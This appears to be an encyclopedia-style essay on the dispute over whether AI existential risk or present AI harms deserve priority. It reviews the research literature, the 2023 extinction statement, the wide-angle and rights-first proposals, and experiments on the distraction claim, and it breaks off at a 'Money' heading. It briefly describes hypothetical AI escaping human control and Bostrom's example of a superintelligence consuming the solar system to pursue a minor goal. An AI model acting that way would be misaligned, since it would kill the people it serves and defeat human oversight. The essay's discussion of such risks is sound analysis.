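# Weighing existential risk from AI against present AI harms

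## The dispute over which AI harms should come first

People worry about two kinds of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Systems already in use help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment, and they sometimes make serious mistakes. Future systems that outdo people at nearly every mental task might escape human control and end the human species. Researchers, charities and governments have limited money and attention to divide between these two problems. For about ten years, people who agree that AI needs far more care than it gets have disagreed, often angrily, about where that care should go first.

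### The terms

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is terminal for a whole people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become.

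Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes losing this potential as getting stuck in a bad set of futures, through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia that can never be undone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition includes more than extinction. If a totalitarian regime used advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, many people would survive, but the loss could still be close to that of extinction. Greaves also notes that writers do not all define the term alike, and that some philosophers doubt whether early extinction would be enormously bad at all.

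In an example from Bostrom, engineers ask a superintelligent system, one far cleverer than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It obeys by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, which kills the person who asked and presumably everyone else. This happens because the engineers mistakenly gave the system a minor goal as though nothing else mattered, not because the system is malicious.

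A catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as a million deaths, from which humanity could recover. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that millions could die if a military built AI into autonomous nuclear weapons and the AI behaved unexpectedly. The system would not have to be superintelligent, and they think that flawed, not very clever AI makes such an accident more likely. Whether a risk is catastrophic or existential depends on scale. Bostrom considers a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan recoverable, but thinks an all-out war between the great powers might not be.

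A present harm is one that AI systems in use today are causing, such as a wrongful denial of benefits or false information. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority relied on AI-generated risk profiles, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large sums back. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty.

Some present harms also wrong their victims, for example by discriminating against them, and these are present injustices. Brauner and Chan give the example of a health system that meant to give care to the patients who needed it most. Its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. Institutional racism had kept spending on Black patients low, so the algorithm discriminated against them. The Dutch affair was surely an injustice too, since officials accused innocent people. But a chatbot that misstates a train time harms the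 traveller without wronging anyone.

### Two communities, and what the usual portrait leaves out

Most researchers who work on these problems belong, at least loosely, to one of two communities, AI safety and AI ethics. According to Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, AI safety concentrates on what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, while AI ethics concentrates on issues with present technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and data centres' energy use.

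The AI safety and AI ethics communities have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety community to philosophical work on superintelligence and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. It traces the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and to demands for fairness, accountability and transparency. One of the ethics community's best-known figures is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots.

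The two groups also tend to explain failures differently, though in the case of the health algorithm both explanations are correct. A safety researcher sees a badly specified objective, because the designers had the algorithm predict spending when they wanted it to predict need. An ethics researcher asks why hospitals had spent less on Black patients to begin with, and who is responsible for using the system on them.

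There is some evidence for the usual portrait of two separate camps. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. But they also class 51 percent of authors with at least two papers as "mixed", which is more than the pure safety and pure ethics authors combined. That figure probably overstates how many people work on both, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by counting keywords, and a single ethics term in an otherwise technical paper is enough to make its author mixed. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps.

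Not everyone in AI safety works on extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail when their data are messy or unusual. Their method favours that result, because they searched for words like "robust", took mainly peer-reviewed work, and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review does show that a large body of safety research on current systems exists, but not what share of the field it makes up. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects on similar grounds to any definition that reserves the field for catastrophes from future AI.

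*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) identifies an underlying factual disagreement over how likely people are to build AI they cannot control. Safety researchers mostly think there is a substantial chance of this, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two camps also differ in their values. The safety agenda leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics agenda leans towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. These two disagreements need not go together, since someone who puts the worst-off first can also think that uncontrollable AI is likely, a combination that fits neither camp's stereotype.

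The debate also has more than two sides. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several others, including "accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible, and a populist right that fears for jobs and traditional values. Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety camp, looked for equal hostility between the safety and ethics camps but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp.

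### The 2023 statement and the editorial in *Nature*

Many of those calls followed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The statement, quoted in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, but that point played little part in the dispute that followed.

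About a month later, the editors of *Nature* took the opposite side in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once. They added a rule from ordinary risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Both men have led a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so they were not neutral, but their position does not affect whether the rule is sound.

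Richards and colleagues gave the critics' case at greater length. They accept that some research on extinction should continue but reject the word "priority", because legislatures pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems. Their argument relies on the distraction claim, which holds that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. Brauner and Chan, who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, called the choice a false dichotomy, arguing that the same causes, such as competitive pressure and weak accountability, produce both kinds of harm. Their position is close to the wide-angle view, set out in a 2024 paper, that existential risk deserves serious attention alongside present harms, other large risks and the benefits of AI.

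By late 2026 the dispute was louder and had more sides. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive and others then called for a slowdown. In November the business professor Ethan Mollick complained to Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that the focus on existential risk was crowding out questions about jobs. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* takes a third position, arguing that the warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, while granting that governments spend far too little on guarding against catastrophes.

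### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

People often call present harms "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that these two words run together four separate questions:

- **Capabilities.** Does the worry concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts.** Do the effects on society come soon or far in the future?
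- **Certainty.** How well do researchers understand the harm, and how sure of it are they?
- **Extremity.** How large could the harm be?

The answers to each question lie on a scale, and a position on one scale does not determine the position on another. The nuclear accident described above could involve an existing kind of AI and cause deaths soon, which makes it "near-term", but it is also speculative and enormous, which makes it "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that today's algorithms might deepen inequality in ways that last for generations. They worry that researchers neglect such problems, which combine current technology with distant impacts, because neither camp thinks of them as its own.

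Loose labels also lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem today.

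Bristow and colleagues note that the term "near-term" can belittle people who fight discrimination by implying that they are short-sighted, even though discrimination will persist for a long time. The term "long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves.

The most obvious problem with the label "long-term" is that it may now be false. In 2020, the most ambitious forecast that Häggström cites put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By mid-2024, many estimates had fallen to under ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping the term. Many forecasters now expect very powerful AI within a few years. They may be wrong, but if they are right, existential risk from AI threatens people alive today, and caring about it requires no special concern for distant generations.

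### Expected value and an invented funding choice

Comparing a certain, limited harm with an uncertain, enormous one requires a way to combine probability and size. The standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the probability of one outcome, and each v is the value of that outcome. If a rescue has a 10 percent chance of saving 50 people and otherwise saves nobody, its expected value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0, or 5 lives. This is an average over many such attempts, since any single rescue saves either 50 people or nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether the average should guide a choice that comes only once.

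The following case and its figures are invented. A public fund has $100 million to spend on reducing harm from AI, and its board is considering two proposals.

**Project A** is certain to restore benefits to 50,000 people from whom an AI system has wrongly withheld them. The gain to each person is worth half a healthy life-year, meaning half a year lived in full health.

**Project B** lowers the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people on Earth by an absolute one in a million, for example from 5 percent to 4.9999 percent. If that happened, each person would lose an average of 40 years of life.

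A real board would not have such precise figures, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of human extinction. The example assumes that change so that two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what the board should do. They might disagree about how much it matters that Project A would help identifiable people with a grievance, whereas if extinction never comes, no one will be able to tell whether Project B helped prevent it. They might also disagree about whether to count future people, since the figure of 40 life-years covers only people alive now and leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived.

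## The wide-angle proposal and the replies to it

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a paper by five bioethicists in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, sets out the wide-angle view. It begins with a Buddhist tale about a hare that runs off when a ripe fruit falls on its head, convinced that the earth is ending. Deer, buffalo, tigers and elephants join the stampede, and all of them would have run into the sea if a lion had not told them not to be afraid. The tale is harsher on alarm than the paper's conclusion is, since the hare was simply wrong, whereas Jecker and colleagues conclude that people should take existential risk from AI seriously. Their argument shows both dismissiveness and concern about that risk throughout.

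### Who gives the warnings

Jecker and colleagues first look at who is raising the alarm. Many of the best-known warnings come from people who run or finance technology companies, such as Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they offer ethical guidance about it, because their interest in profit tends to bias their judgement. Their staff may also favour the concerns of the societies they know, and most powerful technology firms are in rich Western countries. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles, and African and South American countries for none.

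Jecker was blunter in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, saying that technology workers have no formal training in ethics and should not lead public debates about it. Most of them also do not have to worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will deny them a job or a loan.

A conflict of interest is a good reason to check what someone claims, but it cannot show that the claim is false. In one of the published commentaries, *Existential risk and the justice turn in bioethics*, Corsico (2024) accepts that readers are entitled to know the personal circumstances behind an argument. This is why journals ask authors to declare their interests. Journals also often hide authors' names from reviewers, which makes sense only if an argument has merits that do not depend on who makes it.

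The direction of the bias is also unclear. An executive may gain if the public believes that the company's product is powerful enough to end the world, but that belief also makes regulation more likely. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, is a university researcher with different incentives. Industry money is also hard to avoid. Jecker's own example of a good direction for the debate was a partnership between the University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba, with investment from Amazon and Nvidia.

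There is better evidence for a related complaint, that a small group decided how much the risk matters. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* traces how Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, made AI safety a priority. Its staff held informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already publicly warned about the risk. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, concluded that no academic field could claim to be the home of expertise on the subject. If he was right, Open Philanthropy had no neutral panel to consult, but it could still have predicted the answers of the people it chose to ask.

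### The objections to longtermism

Jecker and colleagues trace a second set of warnings to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They think people who warn of an AI catastrophe draw on longtermism to justify themselves, though longtermists don't have to believe in such a catastrophe. They quote Ord's argument for longtermism, which is that neglecting the future favours the tiny minority of humans who happen to be alive now. The philosopher William MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and then consider what they would want the present generation to do.

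Jecker and colleagues first object that the people who claim to speak for all humanity are not representative of it. A 2022 article in *Time* described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. They argue that this matters because a narrow group may pass its biases on to the AI systems it builds. This is a reasonable worry about who builds AI, but it has little bearing on whether future people matter morally.

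The second objection appeals to epistemic justice, which is fairness in how people produce knowledge and in whose beliefs they treat as credible. Longtermism is meant to be an ethic for everyone, but Jecker and colleagues think it rests on utilitarianism, which they call characteristically Western. Utilitarians hold that people should maximise total well-being, counting everyone impartially. Many other traditions start from a person's ties to family and community, and do not treat those ties as a means to greater total well-being. An ethic that claims to be universal should answer those traditions. The objection shows that longtermists still have some of that work to do, but not that they would fail at it.

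Local knowledge matters too. According to figures that Jecker and colleagues cite, an average American household can generate a new piece of data every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people have no internet access, generates none. Developers who train a system on such data will leave out people in Mozambique and may not notice.

MacAskill has compared longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thank. Jecker and colleagues reply that those movements fought injustices of their own time. They also argue that people who never come to exist are not wronged, a claim that philosophers dispute.

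These objections to longtermism all concern the far future, so someone who accepts them can still fear that AI will kill people alive today. In the hypothetical funding choice, Project B's value comes entirely from people now living, so the objections give the board no reason to reject it.

### A response in proportion

Jecker and colleagues complain that most discussions of existential risk from AI leave out other threats on the same scale, and they list nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, climate change, and drug-resistant microbes. They consider it plausible to assume that these threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential. They therefore argue that the response to AI should be in proportion to the response to the other threats, and that halting AI development while doing little about nuclear weapons or the climate seems inconsistent.

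They offer no estimates for the assumption, and it is far from obvious. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* compares AI with solar flares, super-volcanoes and pandemics, and concludes that AI most likely poses the highest existential risk of the four, though it is also the hardest to predict. The paper does not rank nuclear war or climate change. But *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live. Jecker and colleagues describe weapons that could end millions of lives and extreme weather that could destroy entire communities. Those risks would be catastrophic, but showing that they are existential takes a further argument.

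The figures for AI are no more reliable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Jecker and colleagues themselves note that there are no accident statistics from which to calculate the odds. This counts equally against confident predictions of doom and the confident assumption that AI is no more likely than the rest to end in catastrophe.

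Even if the assumption is true, governments could remove the resulting inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons. A family that has ignored a gas leak for years has no reason to ignore a frayed wire too. The size of a response should also depend on how much a given sum or law would achieve, not just on how likely the danger is, because equally likely dangers can differ greatly in how easy they are to reduce.

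Two practical suggestions remain useful despite these problems. One is to look for policies that reduce several risks at once, since the risks affect each other. For example, AI might speed up green technology, or its heavy electricity use might add to emissions. The other is to use a formula from hazard analysis.

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In the examples Jecker and colleagues give, a safety culture lowers the hazard, designing for safety from the start lowers exposure, and preparing for crises lowers vulnerability. Because the formula multiplies these factors, halving any one of them halves the risk, whatever the risk was to begin with. Engineers can therefore reduce the risk without agreeing on the odds of disaster, though they would still need some idea of the odds to know whether the reduction was worth the effort.

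### The benefits of AI

Jecker and colleagues also want AI's "existential benefits" to be weighed. They cite DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and may speed up drug discovery, and two antibiotics that researchers found with AI's help, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023. They think it reasonable to say that such benefits are at least as likely as existential risks, and warn that slowing AI down would deprive people of them. They also suspect that ethics guidelines, most of which come from the West, focus too much on harm. In a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, 54 percent of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in products that use AI, and 52 percent said that AI made them nervous.

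Here too they give no estimate of likelihood, and likelihood alone would not settle the matter. A new antibiotic may save a great many lives, but the loss of all human life is much larger, so the two would not balance even if they were equally likely. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a postponed benefit can still arrive later, although too late for those who die waiting.

The examples also do not show that slowing down the most advanced AI would mean giving up much. AlphaFold is a specialised tool, and governments could have paused work on powerful general systems without affecting it. Jecker and colleagues anticipate this reply. They allow that longtermists could in principle permit narrow applications while banning advanced ones, but doubt that anyone could tell in practice which research was dangerous. That is a fair worry about enforcement, but if nobody can tell which research is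 dangerous, allowing all of it is risky too.

### Solidarity and ubuntu

Jecker and colleagues suggest that the best way to reduce existential risks might be indirect. Countries whose people trust one another and share strong institutions can respond better to any global threat. They also think closer ties among people alive now could strengthen concern for future generations.

They develop the idea using African philosophy, especially ubuntu, an ethic centred on a person's bonds with a community. They draw on the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who describes past, present and future generations as one family. They also draw on Thaddeus Metz's account, in which membership of the group gives each person such high value that it may be wrong to impose a sacrifice on one to help many. They interpret ubuntu as a "family first" ethic that permits some partiality towards people alive today.

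These ideas do not all support the same conclusion. If the family includes future generations, extinction would end it, so someone who believes in ubuntu has a strong reason to prevent extinction. Partiality towards the living does not help the board choose between the projects, since everyone Project B might save is alive now. Metz's point could favour Project A, but only if leaving 50,000 people without their benefits counts as imposing a sacrifice on them rather than failing to help them. Jecker and colleagues say they mention ubuntu only to illustrate how AI ethics could draw on a wider range of values.

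### Four things to take seriously

They summarize the argument in a four-row table that sorts each concern by whether it comes from AI and whether it is existential, and includes their advice.

| Concern | From AI? | Existential risk? | What Jecker and colleagues advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous AI that could wipe out humanity | Yes | Yes | Take it seriously, without assuming that longtermism is the best response; consider who bears the risks and whose knowledge counts |
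| Nuclear weapons, drug-resistant microbes, pandemics, climate change | No, though AI may make them better or worse | Yes | Take them seriously, study how they interact, and build international solidarity |
| Biased algorithms, false information, loss of creative work, threats to privacy | Yes | No | Take the harm seriously, especially to vulnerable and marginalised groups, and develop strong governance |
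| Great benefits, such as faster progress on drugs and green technology | Yes | No | Take the prospect seriously and weigh benefits together with risks |

The third row has the best evidence. In one preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. A federal court fined an American lawyer $5,000 for a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Jecker and colleagues also cite a 2023 poll in which *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI, and most worried about immediate problems such as biased results and easier fraud. That poll is weaker support than it looks, because it was about the use of AI in science, so respondents would naturally mention problems in their own research.

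The table is a useful checklist for a government that has thought only about runaway AI, or only about biased algorithms. It is less useful for dividing limited money, because the advice in every row is to take the matter seriously. Project B belongs in the first row and Project A in the third. The board could put all $100 million into either one, or split the money, and truthfully say that it had taken both seriously. The special attention that Jecker and colleagues want for disadvantaged groups might lead the board to favour Project A, but they do not say how much reduction in existential risk it should give up to do so. Because the table does not rank its rows, it does not answer the point of Richards and colleagues that legislatures and researchers can do only so much.

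### The commentaries and the authors' reply

The journal published at least six commentaries, several of them more hostile to talk of existential risk than the original paper. In the abstract of *A Sleight of Hand*, Tumilty (2024) objects to weighing all future humanity against the people alive now. Tumilty calls this calculation "a nifty trick" because it lets abstract and uncertain benefits outweigh concrete harms and also tends to suit the status, power and profits of those who perform it. Fleck, in *AI diagnoses terminal illness care limits*, finds a focus on speculative risks "ethically distracting and ethically dangerous", especially in health care, where AI already raises problems of justice. Ye argues that health inequality is urgent whether or not anyone builds more powerful AI.

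In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) look for a middle position. They open by quoting MacAskill in favour of longtermism and Émile Torres, who calls it possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. They distinguish ordinary longtermism from the strong version, which arguably puts future needs before present ones. Taken to an extreme, the strong version might permit people today to neglect or even harm large parts of humanity if enough future people would benefit. Law and colleagues propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that considers both present needs and future risks, drawing on several ethical traditions. Like the wide-angle view, this proposal widens the range of people who count but leaves open how to choose between them.

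The most original reply is Bao and Zeng's *Artificial intelligence risks, attention allocation and priorities*. Jecker and colleagues object that the drama of existential risk draws attention away from everything else. Bao and Zeng suggest that if extinction makes people listen, campaigners can use that interest to introduce them to the rest of AI ethics. They also argue that existential risk seems to dominate the conversation but has not received resources to match, a mismatch the original paper overlooks. If they are right, existential risk may have drawn media attention away from present harms without diverting much of their funding.

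*Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), the authors' reply, begins by agreeing with many of the commentators' points and crediting them with raising concerns the authors had not considered. It then concentrates on the tension between existential risk and justice today, starting with Corsico's suggestion that this tension is part of a larger shift within bioethics.

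The reply's title and the authors' blog post are both much less balanced than the paper's conclusion. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write that the danger of catastrophe talk is that "it sells too well", and that the remedy for AI's harms is to work with people left behind rather than gaze at the distant future. This argument relies on the distraction claim, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) have since tested and disputed in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Anyone who rejects that claim can still hold the wide-angle view, since the case for considering every kind of harm does not depend on one crowding out the others.

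### AlgorithmWatch and the rights-first alternative

AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning and research organisation that studies automated decisions, reached a similar position in September 2025 and went further in setting priorities. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of the debate.

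Loi and colleagues accuse people who concentrate on AGI of technological determinism, meaning that they treat its arrival as a given when societies could choose to promote or avoid it. The accusation fits some company executives well, but it fits other people concerned with AGI badly. Loi and colleagues cite the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's appeal to shut down advanced AI development as a pessimistic form of determinism, but someone who thought AGI was inevitable would not call for a shutdown.

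They next criticise false precision. They argue that expected value works best with probabilities that come from repeated trials, such as coin tosses, whereas the probabilities for AGI are personal judgements collected from experts. If even a 1 percent chance of extinction is multiplied by countless future generations, the result outweighs any present concern. This example proves less than they intend, because a 1 percent chance that everyone alive will die would be alarming even if future generations counted for nothing. They are more convincing when they observe that large numbers of future lives are easy to put into a formula while dignity and justice are not, so a calculation that looks neutral can leave out whatever is hard to count.

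Loi and colleagues define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They conclude that it cannot be reconciled with concern for present harms, since one framework "is designed to override the other". That follows for this strong version, but not for the milder view that the long-term future is one important priority among several. Loi and colleagues accept the milder view themselves, since they hold that future people matter and that the present generation should take steps to leave them a decent world.

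Loi and colleagues want to replace the calculation with an approach that puts rights first and gives affected communities a say. They are willing to use forecasts and numbers as long as these do not obscure concerns about justice and autonomy. AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights. It has tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and found that they did not effectively protect regional candidates.

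This is closer to a rule than anything in the four-row table. In a rights-based ethics, they write, gains elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. If wrongly withholding benefits violates a basic right, this principle seems to favor Project A. However, the agency that uses the AI system withheld the benefits, not the fund, and a rule against violating rights does not by itself determine how much a third party should spend on repairing violations that someone else committed. Being killed by an AI system would presumably violate a person's rights too, so the board would still have to compare a certain violation for 50,000 people with a very slight reduction in the chance of a worse one for everyone.

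## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Many critics of extinction warnings rely on the claim that these warnings distract from present harms. This is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it. But present harms could lose at least four things: public concern, news coverage, funding and researchers, and legislators' time. Any of these can decline without the others. For example, voters might worry about biased algorithms as much as ever while their parliament spends a year on superintelligence.

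### The argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the claim in interviews and opinion pieces, without setting out its steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
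- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

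Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this better than extinction warnings do, because its success attracted investors and the resulting race then worried people. They are probably right about most of the money, but worry can also lead to investment. People who feared dangerous AI founded some of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic.

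Executives are prominent in the policy debate, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries without any such statement, usually by playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they add that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulating AI companies now.

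They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. Google's chief executive told staff that biased images from its Gemini model were "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to publicise those risks would be unlikely to do this. These two anecdotes cannot establish how a whole industry talks. On the fourth effect, they find that politicians have kept legislating about present harms.

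They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. But they concede that the four effects could cause some distraction, since priorities sometimes conflict. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harms, but on some views it does nothing about existential risk. Overall, they find the distraction claim largely unsupported.

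Risto Uuk, a co-author of the analysis by Swoboda and colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The analysis is careful, but it requires critics to show all four effects, when one would be enough if it were large. It also leaves out research and charitable money, although Richards and colleagues complained specifically about how many problems academics can study. The causal link that Swoboda and colleagues say nobody has shown may still exist.

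### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. One group read five items about existential risk, another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

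In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Study 2, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened. Study 3 measured all three. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on ratings of immediate risks. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

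| Rating of immediate risks | First measurement | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, scale of 1 to 5 | Study 1: +0.18 (adjusted p below 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | Study 2: +0.36 (adjusted p = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted p = 0.71) |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | Study 2: −0.42 (adjusted p = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted p = 0.67) |

Five of the six numbers are positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only one of those is statistically solid. The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. This result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance by only 0.001, so it can't be dismissed. Study 3 had more participants and did not replicate it, but the two studies were not identical. Half of Study 2's participants were British,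 and each rated one statement about immediate risks, whereas Study 3's participants were all American and rated every statement. Any such effect is probably small and unreliable.

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in Study 3 considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally and suggests that they were not judging scale carefully.

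A rating scale also doesn't force people to choose between risks, since they can give both a 10. And the experiment gave participants something extra to read, whereas a front-page story about extinction takes the place of another story. The effect of reading five headlines once cannot show how years of coverage change public opinion. It shows even less about budgets and laws, which depend on foundation staff, ministers and lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open who sets institutions' agendas and where funding and expertise go. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view.

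In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used a forced-choice survey to ask 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

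The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. Wording clearly matters, since one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Still, the result weakens Bao and Zeng's suggestion that campaigners could use interest in extinction to introduce people to the rest of AI ethics. It also weakens the distraction claim, at least for the public, because a message that moves so few people is unlikely to crowd out worries about work and children.

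### News coverage

The evidence on journalism is more limited. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That research describes what newspapers printed, but showing that warnings of extinction drew attention from present harms would also require knowing what the newspapers would have printed otherwise.

Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis that Grunewald made in 2023, after extinction had been in the news for several months. Grunewald found that Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations were at least as common as before, and that several of the researchers gained Twitter followers faster. A statistical model of the search data showed mostly no clear effect. In the model, more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat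 more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, called each piece of evidence weak and acknowledged that the model left out other likely causes. The analysis covers only the first months of the dispute, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Later search data show a similar pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, even around the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Search data are volatile, but on this evidence a present harm did more than any extinction warning to interest people in regulating AI.

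Funders are now trying to influence coverage directly. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement is paying for reporting on AI. Foundations more concerned with present harms have given $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center, which trains and supports journalists who cover AI. Stories about extinction risk and stories about present harms could both become more common if the money pays for additional reporters, but one kind could displace the other if it mainly changes what existing reporters write about.

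### Money

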